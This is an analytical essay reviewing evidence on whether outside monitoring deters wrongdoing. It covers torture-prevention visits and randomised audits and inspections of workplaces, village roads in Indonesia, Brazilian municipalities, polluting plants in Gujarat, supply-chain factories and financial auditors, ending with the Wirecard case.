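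The visits had exposed torture throughout the 1990s, but this sequence suggests that outside scrutiny became more effective once the prospect of EU membership gave politicians a reason to control their police. When the governments of the early 2010s neglected many of the safeguards, torture rose again. CPT delegations returned in 2017 and 2019 and interviewed hundreds of people who were or had recently been in police custody. Turkish Minute reported that their findings included several allegations of abuse.

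Petersen suspects that part of the earlier success was illusory, because officers may have switched to methods that were harder to detect, or that the authorities could classify as mere ill-treatment, which the study did not count. Carver and Handley reply that they applied the UN definition of torture, whatever the Turkish authorities called it, and that their measure of severity did not depend on visible marks. This answers the objection about classification, but the researchers still relied heavily on other people's reports, which would have included fewer cases if the new methods made torture harder to prove.

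### How much weight the study can bear

Governments choose whether to introduce safeguards and whether to admit monitors. A government that has decided to end torture will probably do both, and one that has already ended it has less to fear from visitors. Either could produce the correlations even if the visits achieved nothing. Carver and Handley accept that reforming governments tend to introduce several measures at once. They deliberately left political will out of the study and asked which methods work best when a government wants to end torture. Their findings are useful to such a government, but they provide little evidence about whether visits restrain one that wants to go on torturing.

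The 480 country-years are also weaker evidence than 480 independent observations would be, because they come from only 16 countries and each country's score is much like its score the year before. Monitoring spread while average torture fell, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A researcher who knew how a country's police treated suspects would also have found it hard to score the safeguards and the torture independently, although colleagues reviewed the torture scores.

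Countries with the same torture score can differ greatly. In Petersen's example, a country with a few cases of severe torture spread across its territory scores 3, and so does a country where police routinely use less severe torture in half the territory.

His main criticism is about how the measures interact. Suppose monitors visit a police station, find that families are not hearing about arrests, and persuade the government to require a phone call. If torture then declines, a statistical model containing both measures will attribute the decline to the phone call, even though it would not have happened without the monitors. Carver and Handley answer that the safeguard is still what reduces torture, and that a government can introduce it without prompting from monitors, as Britain did. Both points are correct, and it makes sense to look at the safeguard when asking what protects a suspect.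 But an assessment of what monitoring achieves has to count the safeguards it brought about. Carver has since said that the study probably underestimates this indirect effect, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients*.

Petersen also objects to averaging good monitoring with bad. If you mix a cup of boiling water with 15 cups at 20°C, he writes, you get water at 25°C, which doesn't show that one cup was boiling. Carver and Handley respond that their analysis did take quality into account, because weaker monitoring bodies received lower scores. But a three-point scale can't distinguish well between an adequate programme and one as intensive as Georgia's.

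APT sponsored the study and could have influenced the result, but it says that the lead researchers worked independently, devised the method and chose the countries themselves. The results are also some evidence against such influence, because APT was founded to promote visits and is unlikely to have wanted them to rank below detention safeguards and prosecutions.

APT claims more in its summary than the study supports. It says that torture decreased in all 16 countries, but the researchers found no torture in Norway, so it could not have decreased there, and Petersen describes India's level as high throughout. APT also says that the research showed a reduction in ill-treatment, which the researchers had excluded from the study. In 2016 it wrote that monitoring bodies had "a clear effect on reducing torture", although it acknowledged in the same article that only two of the countries had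 had a working national preventive mechanism, and only for part of the period. Carver himself makes the more modest claim that monitoring has a positive effect, but a smaller one than detention safeguards.

### Research on the visiting bodies since then

Researchers have produced little evidence on whether national preventive mechanisms reduce torture. Carver and Handley (2020), in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, proposed a method for judging how well these bodies work and what effect they have. Five years later, Heintze still found only limited research on their contribution, most of it based on surveys in a few countries. Her paper is mainly about why governments create strong or weak mechanisms.

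An older study by Meehan used the CPT's reports as data and concluded that its visits had improved human rights in prisons. This is more direct evidence on visits than Carver and Handley's, but it depends on the inspectors' own accounts. If guards behaved better only while the delegation was there, the reports would show an improvement that prisoners did not experience the rest of the time.

Chang (2018), in *Another Empty Promise?*, looked at which states join OPCAT and what they do afterwards. States that violate human rights were not deterred from joining, which suggests that their governments did not expect the visits to do them much harm. Most members gave the UN subcommittee unhindered access, but about half had not asked it to publish its reports, and about a third had not set up a national mechanism. By late 2025 the share without a mechanism had fallen to about a sixth, when APT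 counted 95 member states and 79 national mechanisms. But having a mechanism does not guarantee that it works. The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) surveyed 26 countries for its *Index highlights* and found that 14 had one, but it judged the bodies underdeveloped or absent in most of the countries.

In April 2026 the CPT warned that ill-treatment was returning to places where it had seen real progress, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe's Committee against Torture warns of deterioration in prison conditions*. The committee has decades of experience in these places and was comparing them with their own past, so it is less likely that more visits just uncovered more abuse. Governments can also withdraw from the convention that provides for the visits. Russia told the Council of Europe in October 2025 that it was doing so, with effect a year later.

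### Torture without marks and prisoners without records

Some critics think monitoring mainly makes torturers more careful. Darius Rejali, an American political scientist, makes this case in *Torture and Democracy* (2007), a history of torture techniques. He argues that when police and soldiers expect journalists, courts or human rights groups to examine their prisoners, those who still want to torture turn to methods that leave no lasting marks, such as electric shocks, near-drowning, forced standing or sleep deprivation. Democracies such as Britain, France and the United States led the way in using these methods because outsiders watched their officials more closely. The methods became common in dictatorships later, as international monitoring spread.

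If Rejali is right, visits can lower the chance of detecting the torture that remains. A doctor who examines a prisoner kept awake for a week may find nothing to photograph. The authorities can then cite the clean medical report, or the visit itself, as evidence that no torture took place. Petersen, who has spent years carrying out such visits, also fears this. He says where outsiders have some access to information, torturers use methods such as suffocation with a plastic bag, which are far harder to document than broken bones.

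Officials can also hide prisoners from inspectors. In 2004 Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq for the US Army, reported that military police had moved a handful of unregistered detainees around the prison to keep them from a visiting Red Cross team. Other American agents had brought these detainees to the prison. The CIA held other prisoners in secret sites abroad, where the Red Cross could not visit them.

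Reform in Kyrgyzstan gave police a reason to keep suspects out of official custody. Detainees there had safeguards and a monitoring body, so officers delayed taking people to police stations after arrest and did not tell their families. OpenGlobalRights describes suspects held in vehicles and flats. Turkish police also resorted to unofficial detention after safeguards were introduced. Monitors with the right to enter every police station would not have found these people.

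These cases show that inspection changes what torturers do, but they do not show that the amount of torture stays the same. Rejali's history is strong evidence about methods, but it cannot be used to work out how many people were tortured. Officers who have to find a flat, keep a suspect there and rely on colleagues to say nothing face difficulties that they did not face in their own station, and some will decide that a confession is not worth the trouble. Carver and Handley's figures fit this view, since torture was lowest where police did not use unofficial detention, although the same figures would appear if governments that opposed torture had banned both torture and unofficial detention.

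Monitors can adapt as well. Prisoners can describe torture that leaves no marks, and if several who have never met independently describe the same room and the same use of a plastic bag, their accounts are hard to dismiss. Private interviews are therefore more important than medical examinations, and reprisals against the prisoners who give them are more damaging. Hidden detention is harder to deal with, but most people who pass through it eventually arrive in an official cell. A monitor can then ask the prisoner and the family when the arrest happened and compare their answers with the time in the police register. In Kyrgyzstan, this would mean asking about the missing hours between arrest and registration.

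## Do inspections reduce wrongdoing by firms and officials?

Studies of prison visits are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to let the visitors in. The evidence on firms and local officials is better because some regulators choose whom to inspect by lottery, and a few have let researchers design the experiment. The results vary widely, partly because the kinds of wrongdoing differ. An inspector can see that a workshop owner has neglected to fit a guard to a saw, but a village official who bills the government for gravel that never arrived will try to deceive the auditor with a false receipt. If inspection reduced only neglect, it would be of little use against misconduct that people deliberately hide.

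### Hazards that nobody hides

The California study of random safety inspections covered workplaces in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. Levine and colleagues found that after an inspection, annual injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. The improvement lasted throughout the five years that the researchers followed the firms. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness. All the firms had a single site and they averaged 34 workers, so the result may not apply to large companies.

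The comparison was also slightly weaker than a true lottery would have allowed. The researchers knew which firms the regulator had drawn, but not the full list it had drawn from, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. Some of the matches may have been firms that the lottery had picked but the inspectors had decided not to visit. In its review of the work by Levine and colleagues, the US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as only moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

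A much larger study of federal inspections found a smaller effect. In a programme for workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, OSHA often chose which ones to inspect each year by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the inspection year and the next three, workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces drawn and later visited 24% of the others.

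The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This estimate covers a longer period than the 3% figure and measures the effect of an actual visit rather than of being selected for inspection. But the researchers publicly committed to the analysis behind the 3% before they carried it out, so there is less reason to suspect that they chose the method that gave the best result. OSHA's injury data come from employers, so if inspected employers began recording injuries more fully, the true reduction was larger than either figure.

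It is unclear how much of this is deterrence. Levine and colleagues suggest that an inspected firm may fix the cited violation, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety. An owner who learns from an inspector that a machine is dangerous might fix it even without the threat of a fine. The California study also could not measure whether the chance of an inspection made other workplaces safer.

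Hospital inspectors also deal largely with neglect, and the evidence on their effect is thinner. Flodgren, Gonçalves‐Bradley and Pomey (2016), in the Cochrane review *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, looked for controlled studies of whether inspection improves care and found two. According to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, one was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals, and the other tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, as inspectors visited British hospitals. In South Africa only one of eight indicators improved significantly, and it was the nurses' own opinion of the quality of care. Even if inspection had no effect, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one such result, assuming the indicators were independent. The British inspections had no statistically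 significant effect on infections.

Two studies are too few to conclude that hospital inspections don't work. The studies may also miss improvements that hospitals make before inspectors arrive, through the "anticipatory" mechanism described in *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care*. If staff start cleaning the wards properly when they hear that inspectors are coming, comparing the weeks just before and after the visit will show no change.

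### Gravel that never reached the road

The best evidence on concealed misconduct comes from village roads in Java. Villages could win a grant from a national development programme, financed by a World Bank loan, to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Each village elected a team to buy the materials and hire the workers. The team could steal by claiming for more gravel or more days of work than had gone into the road. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects.

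Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the probability of a government audit to 100% for some of the 608 villages he studied. Villagers learned at a meeting that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings in public. The meeting took place after the village had settled its project's design and budget, but before anyone had bought materials. Olken randomised this threat of audit by subdistrict, each containing several villages, because officials in a comparison village might otherwise have feared that auditors visiting their neighbours would visit them too.

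Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. His own engineers went to each finished road, dug ten holes 40 centimetres square at random points, and measured how much sand, rock and gravel was in them. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. From this Olken estimated what the road had cost and compared it with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the back of a truck, so he built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody is stealing. Villagers did not know about the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived.

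About 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in the comparison villages, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Across his calculations, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. One calculation gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant. It compares villages only within groups of similar subdistricts, and 13 of the 50 groups drop out because all their villages, or none, were due for an audit. When Olken includes the culverts, retaining walls and other small structures built with the roads, fewer villages drop out and the same method gives a reduction of nine points.

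The timing of the visits makes it fairly clear that the threat of an audit deterred officials from stealing. Auditors visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction, to prove the threat was real, and went to all the villages only after the engineers had finished measuring. Missing spending did not differ significantly between the villages that had already had a visit and those still waiting for one, so officials apparently stole less because they expected the auditors, not because the auditors had made them correct anything. Villages expecting an audit also seem to have put more materials and paid labour into their roads, which suggests that officials had not just become better at bookkeeping, although this increase is not statistically significant.

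Yet nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain, probably because the findings were unlikely to lead to punishment. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In 38% of villages the team had not followed the rules for buying materials, and in 17% it lacked receipts. Villages that the auditors scored worse on administration also had more money missing, but a missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement does not prove that anyone stole the cement. The auditors had hardly any evidence that would have supported a prosecution, and village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case.

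Officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because a village head whom the auditors embarrassed in public could lose the next election. The audits had their largest effect where the head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages. Comparing villages by election date is less reliable than the main comparison, because he did not assign elections at random, but the result fits the theory that inspections deter more when exposure has worse consequences.

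The auditors didn't check who got the paid jobs on the road, and officials facing an audit gave more of them to their relatives (see the later section on displacement). Even so, each audit reduced theft by about $468 and cost the programme about $335. Olken thinks auditing a quarter or a half of projects might achieve most of the reduction for much less money, but he did not test this.

He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Handing out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where the team accounted for its spending, but had little effect on missing money overall. Theft of wages fell, probably because workers wanted the pay they were owed, but theft of materials did not. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing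 spending, but only where no audit was due. This may be because people stop watching their officials when they believe a professional will. Outside inspection may therefore achieve less than expected, because it partly replaces scrutiny that insiders would have provided.

### Mayors who expect auditors

Brazil has tried something similar on a national scale. Its federal government gives municipalities money for schools, clinics and sanitation, and elected mayors have a large say in how to spend it. Some mayors steal it, often with fake receipts or payments to firms that exist only on paper. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks. They examine the accounts and check that the schools and clinics the town has paid for exist. The office publishes the reports and passes them to prosecutors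 and the police.

By February 2015, Brazil's federal government had audited 1,949 municipalities chosen by lottery, some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn in the next lottery, so this difference is the effect of having been audited, on top of any effect the lottery has on every mayor in the country.

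Avis and colleagues think that an audit made the danger of future audits seem more real to Brazilian mayors, who did not know how many lotteries the government would hold. A mayor who knew the exact odds would have no reason to be more afraid after an audit than before it. The audits also produced general deterrence, which supports this explanation. In municipalities with local media, each additional neighbour that auditors had visited reduced corruption by 7.5%, although nobody had inspected the municipality itself.

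In the published version of their article, Avis and colleagues also report that an earlier audit made a later police operation or conviction 20% more likely. They built a mathematical model of mayors and voters to separate the effects of fear of punishment, fear of losing an election, and voters replacing corrupt mayors. In the model, fear of punishment explains 72% of the reduction in corruption. This estimate is less certain than the 8% figure because it depends on assumptions about how mayors and voters think. It also covers more than legal punishment, since what the researchers call legal costs can include damage to a mayor's reputation.

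Not everyone involved was punished. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior municipal bureaucrats stayed in office after the audits, even when auditors had strong evidence of corruption. If the bureaucrats expected to keep their jobs, the audits gave them little reason to stop any corrupt behaviour.

A separate Brazilian experiment tested the threat of an audit more directly. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised each municipality's chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, according to Avis and colleagues' summary of a study by Zamboni and Litschig.

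The weak point of the main Brazilian study is that it counts only the corruption auditors found, so mayors who had learned to hide it better would look like mayors who had stopped. Avis and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of it, but they had nothing like Olken's core samples to settle the matter. Their model also predicts that raising the perceived chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last term. The response could not stay that strong as the chance of an audit kept rising. In Indonesia, a 25-fold increase in that chance reduced missing money by about 30%.

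Audits in Puerto Rico reduced corruption only temporarily. The government has routinely audited municipalities since the 1950s and given the findings to the press (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Some reports happen to come out shortly before an election, in time for voters to use them, and others come out after it. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities with pre-election reports, and more of their mayors won re-election. But later audits of the same municipalities found no less corruption than elsewhere.

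Bobonis and colleagues conclude that voters were choosing politicians who would steal less when voters were about to see the accounts and more at other times. The mayors had changed their behaviour for one audit without becoming more honest, as one would expect from Becker's theory. An earlier audit still had an effect in Brazil, perhaps because mayors there could not know when auditors would return, while Puerto Rico's mayors could work out roughly when an audit would matter. But the two places differ in many other ways, including how likely a corrupt mayor is to end up in court.

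### More inspections, little less pollution

The most instructive disappointment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, persuaded the state's pollution regulator to double its inspections of a randomly chosen group of factories and to assign the extra visits at random. J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on anti-poverty policy, lists 960 plants in the study. (Some of the same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditors, which the next section describes.)

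Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the pollution limits. Yet they complied only slightly more often. A regulator that judged the experiment by inspections and citations, its usual measures of activity, would have greatly overestimated the improvement in compliance.

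The extra citations made little difference because most of them had few consequences. Duflo and colleagues used records of 10,000 dealings between factories and the regulator to estimate what an inspection eventually costs a factory. By their estimate, the average inspection in the treatment group imposed only about half the cost of an ordinary one. The regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the additional visits did not make it more likely to find factories emitting more than five times the legal limit. In terms of the inspection game, the regulator had raised the probability of a visit without raising the penalty that most factories could expect, so a factory moderately over the limit could receive another citation and continue as before.

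The regulator had targeted its original, smaller number of visits quite well. Half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it suspected of polluting most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. It did this with poor information about which factories were polluting, and could have reduced emissions further with better measurements.

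Choosing factories at random keeps every factory at risk of a visit, but many visits go to factories that have done nothing seriously wrong. An inspector with good information can do better by going where the harm is. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries in American workplaces by sending inspectors where visits were expected to prevent the most. Targeting requires some sign of where the trouble is, though. OSHA can use injury rates, but a regulator has no such sign when misconduct is successfully hidden.

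### Concealed and neglected violations compared

These experiments suggest that inspection can reduce deliberate, hidden wrongdoing as well as neglect. Audits in Indonesia reduced missing money by a larger proportion than inspections reduced injuries at American workplaces, and the officials in Java were hiding their theft. The comparison somewhat favours the Indonesian audits, because Olken made them certain for a single project, while the workplace studies measured effects for years after one visit.

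The Brazilian audits allow a better comparison, because the same auditors recorded both corruption and mismanagement in the same towns. Avis and colleagues found that corruption fell after an earlier audit, but mismanagement, such as careless administration that enriches nobody, did not. A mayor can stop diverting money when the risk of getting caught rises, but a clerk who doesn't understand the purchasing rules may still get the paperwork wrong despite being just as afraid of the auditors. Threats alone may therefore do little to reduce incompetence. The California inspections may have reduced injuries partly because the inspector also told the owner what was wrong.

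Deliberate misconduct may therefore be easier to deter than neglect, provided inspectors have a realistic chance of exposing it. They did in these cases because the thieves left evidence that was hard to remove. Inspectors could dig into a road to check whether gravel was missing. In Brazil, the federal government knew how much money it had sent, and auditors could check whether the school it had paid for existed. The audits in Java were weakest where they depended on paperwork, since the team that spent the money also kept the receipts. None of these experiments tested misconduct where the only evidence is in records the suspect controls.

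The consequences of exposure mattered as well. The table gives each study's main result, along with what the inspected party had to fear.

| Study | Setting | What was hidden | Effect | Sanction behind the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Dangerous workplaces in California | Usually nothing; hazards were neglected | 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs | Fines and orders to fix hazards |
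| Johnson and colleagues | High-injury workplaces across the United States | Usually nothing; hazards were neglected | 3% fewer serious injuries where the lottery picked a workplace; 9% fewer per inspection in a later analysis | Fines and orders to fix hazards |
| Flodgren and colleagues | Hospitals in South Africa and Britain | Usually nothing; care fell short of standards | No clear effect, from two studies | Varied between the two programmes |
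| Olken | Village roads in Indonesia | Theft of materials and wages | Missing spending down by about 8 percentage points | Public exposure and lost elections; prosecution was rare |
| Avis and colleagues | Municipalities in Brazil | Theft of federal funds | 8% less corruption after an earlier audit | Police action, conviction and lost elections |
| Bobonis and colleagues | Municipalities in Puerto Rico | Municipal corruption | Considerably less corruption when an audit preceded an election, but no lasting reduction | Mainly lost elections |
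| Duflo and colleagues | Factories in Gujarat | Pollution above the legal limit | Only slightly better compliance after inspections doubled | Costly penalties, mostly for extreme polluters |

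## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The extra inspectors in Gujarat worked for the state. But private auditors do much of the world's outside checking, and the organisation they check usually chooses and pays them, and can replace them. A company that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year. The prospect of future fees therefore gives auditors a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

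Becker's reasoning about offenders applies to auditors too. One who cares only about money will report honestly when

chance that a false report is exposed × loss if it is > business lost by reporting honestly

If nobody checks the auditor's work, the left-hand side is close to zero, and even a small annual fee exceeds it. The business scholar Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors closely involved with a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing how auditors are paid might achieve little. Researchers in Gujarat tested this.

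### Readings just below the limit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution and ordered the dirtiest plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest in plants hiring their own auditors, so no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could decertify those who filed false reports.

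These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

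The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
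- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

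Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but few of the back-check readings did. There were also more very clean plants in the back-checks than in the auditors' reports, perhaps because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring an excellent result.

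| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

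Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme. The result also counts against the strong form of Bazerman's argument, although auditors newly assigned to a plant by lottery may have had little time to grow close to its managers.

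### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollution combined, but nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

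The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were dirty too.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Plants that had been far over the limit cut their pollution, while those slightly over it mostly did not. This fits the regulator's leniency towards moderate violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Doubling government inspections had not helped the regulator find more of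 the extreme polluters, but making the audits more honest apparently led those polluters to expect to be found.

The deterrence explanation is inferred from which plants cut their pollution. Auditors also advise plants on pollution control, so better audits might have taught managers how to reduce it as well as deterring them, and the dirtiest plants had the most room to improve. Deterrence still seems more likely, because plants moderately over the limit could also have used the advice.

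### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. A regulator therefore can't learn from the experiment whether random assignment would work without back-checks, or whether back-checks would be enough if plants still hired their own auditors.

Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else may have changed that January. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant in the old system reported more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because they realised that the colleges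 might check those too.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than the old routine. The new fee was only about $420 above the average that plants in the old system reported paying. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

The formula at the start of this section suggests why the parts might depend on each other. Under random assignment, an honest auditor no longer loses business, but a lazy one gains no reason to take measurements. Back-checks make exposure more likely, but a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business as long as plants choose their auditors. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody tested it in Gujarat.

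The results persuaded the regulator. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one, reports that the board approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. Two years of results cannot show how well such a system works over the long term, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

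### When the brand pays for the factory audit

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

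The brand pays for some factory audits and the factory or its agent pays for others, which allows a comparison that was not possible in Gujarat. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

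| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent pays, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, rather than all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, rather than all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

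Auditors who return to a factory may find less because they have become friendly with the managers or because they keep looking where they looked last time. Female auditors may find more partly because most of the workers are women, who speak more openly to other women, as auditors told Short and colleagues. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

No one re-inspected the factories to check the auditors' findings, either. Short and colleagues treat more recorded violations as a sign of a better audit, which is reasonable when comparing audits of the same factory, but a strict team could also be recording trivial faults. The audit company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the choice of team was probably unrelated to a factory's behaviour. The choice of who paid is more worrying because it was not random. Brands usually made that choice, though interviewees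 said that a factory's record did not influence them.

If the estimate is right, moving the bill from the factory to the brand makes a modest difference, about the same as replacing an all-male team with a mixed one. The false reports in Gujarat fell by far more, but the reform there changed much else besides the payer. A brand is also an imperfect paymaster. It wants to avoid a scandal, but it may not welcome bad news about a cheap supplier that delivers on time. (The later section on record-keeping deals with factories that falsify the records these auditors read.)

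### Inspecting the financial auditors

After Enron, the United States still let companies hire their own financial auditors, but began to inspect the auditors. A 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which examines a selection of each accounting firm's audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, and it can punish them for poor work. In terms of the formula, the PCAOB raises the chance that an auditor's poor work is discovered, but the client can still switch auditors.

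The best evidence concerns internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and theft out of a company's accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Auditors must issue an adverse opinion if these controls have a serious weakness. Such opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and US regulators suspected that auditors were missing problems. From 2010 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, told its inspectors to examine auditors' work on internal controls more closely.

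Auditors can lose a client by issuing an adverse opinion on its internal controls. Even so, DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised a larger share of their audits. The predicted chance that a client would receive one was 2.0% at a firm with few criticised audits and 5.2% at a firm with many. The extra opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts were misstated, so the firms had not just become harsher with everyone. Large audit firms also charged more afterwards, which suggests they were doing more work.

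All auditors in the United States with listed clients are open to PCAOB inspection, so there is no uninspected group there to compare them with. But some foreign governments bar the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often reported serious control weaknesses and warned that a client might not survive, and their clients manipulated earnings less. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff 2015) also found that inspections of foreign auditors improved the quality of their clients' accounts.

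Auditors' warnings that a company may not survive are weaker evidence of audit quality than they look. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* used PCAOB inspection data and found that inspectors were more likely to find faults in audits that carried such a warning. Auditors may add one to protect themselves when their work is thin. The other measures do not have this problem, and together the studies are reasonable evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work.

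It is less clear that PCAOB inspections expose concealed fraud. Inspectors mainly ask whether an auditor gathered enough evidence for an opinion, which they can judge from the auditor's files. If a client supplied a convincing forgery, those files could appear to support an opinion that is wrong. The engineering colleges in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the chimney emissions again.

### Wirecard's missing money

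The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

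Nobody has shown that EY accepted these documents because Wirecard was paying it. EY said that even a rigorous audit may miss fraud by people working together. An auditor chosen by lottery could also have accepted the same screenshots. But an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to press awkward questions, and EY could have asked the bank directly with very little effort.

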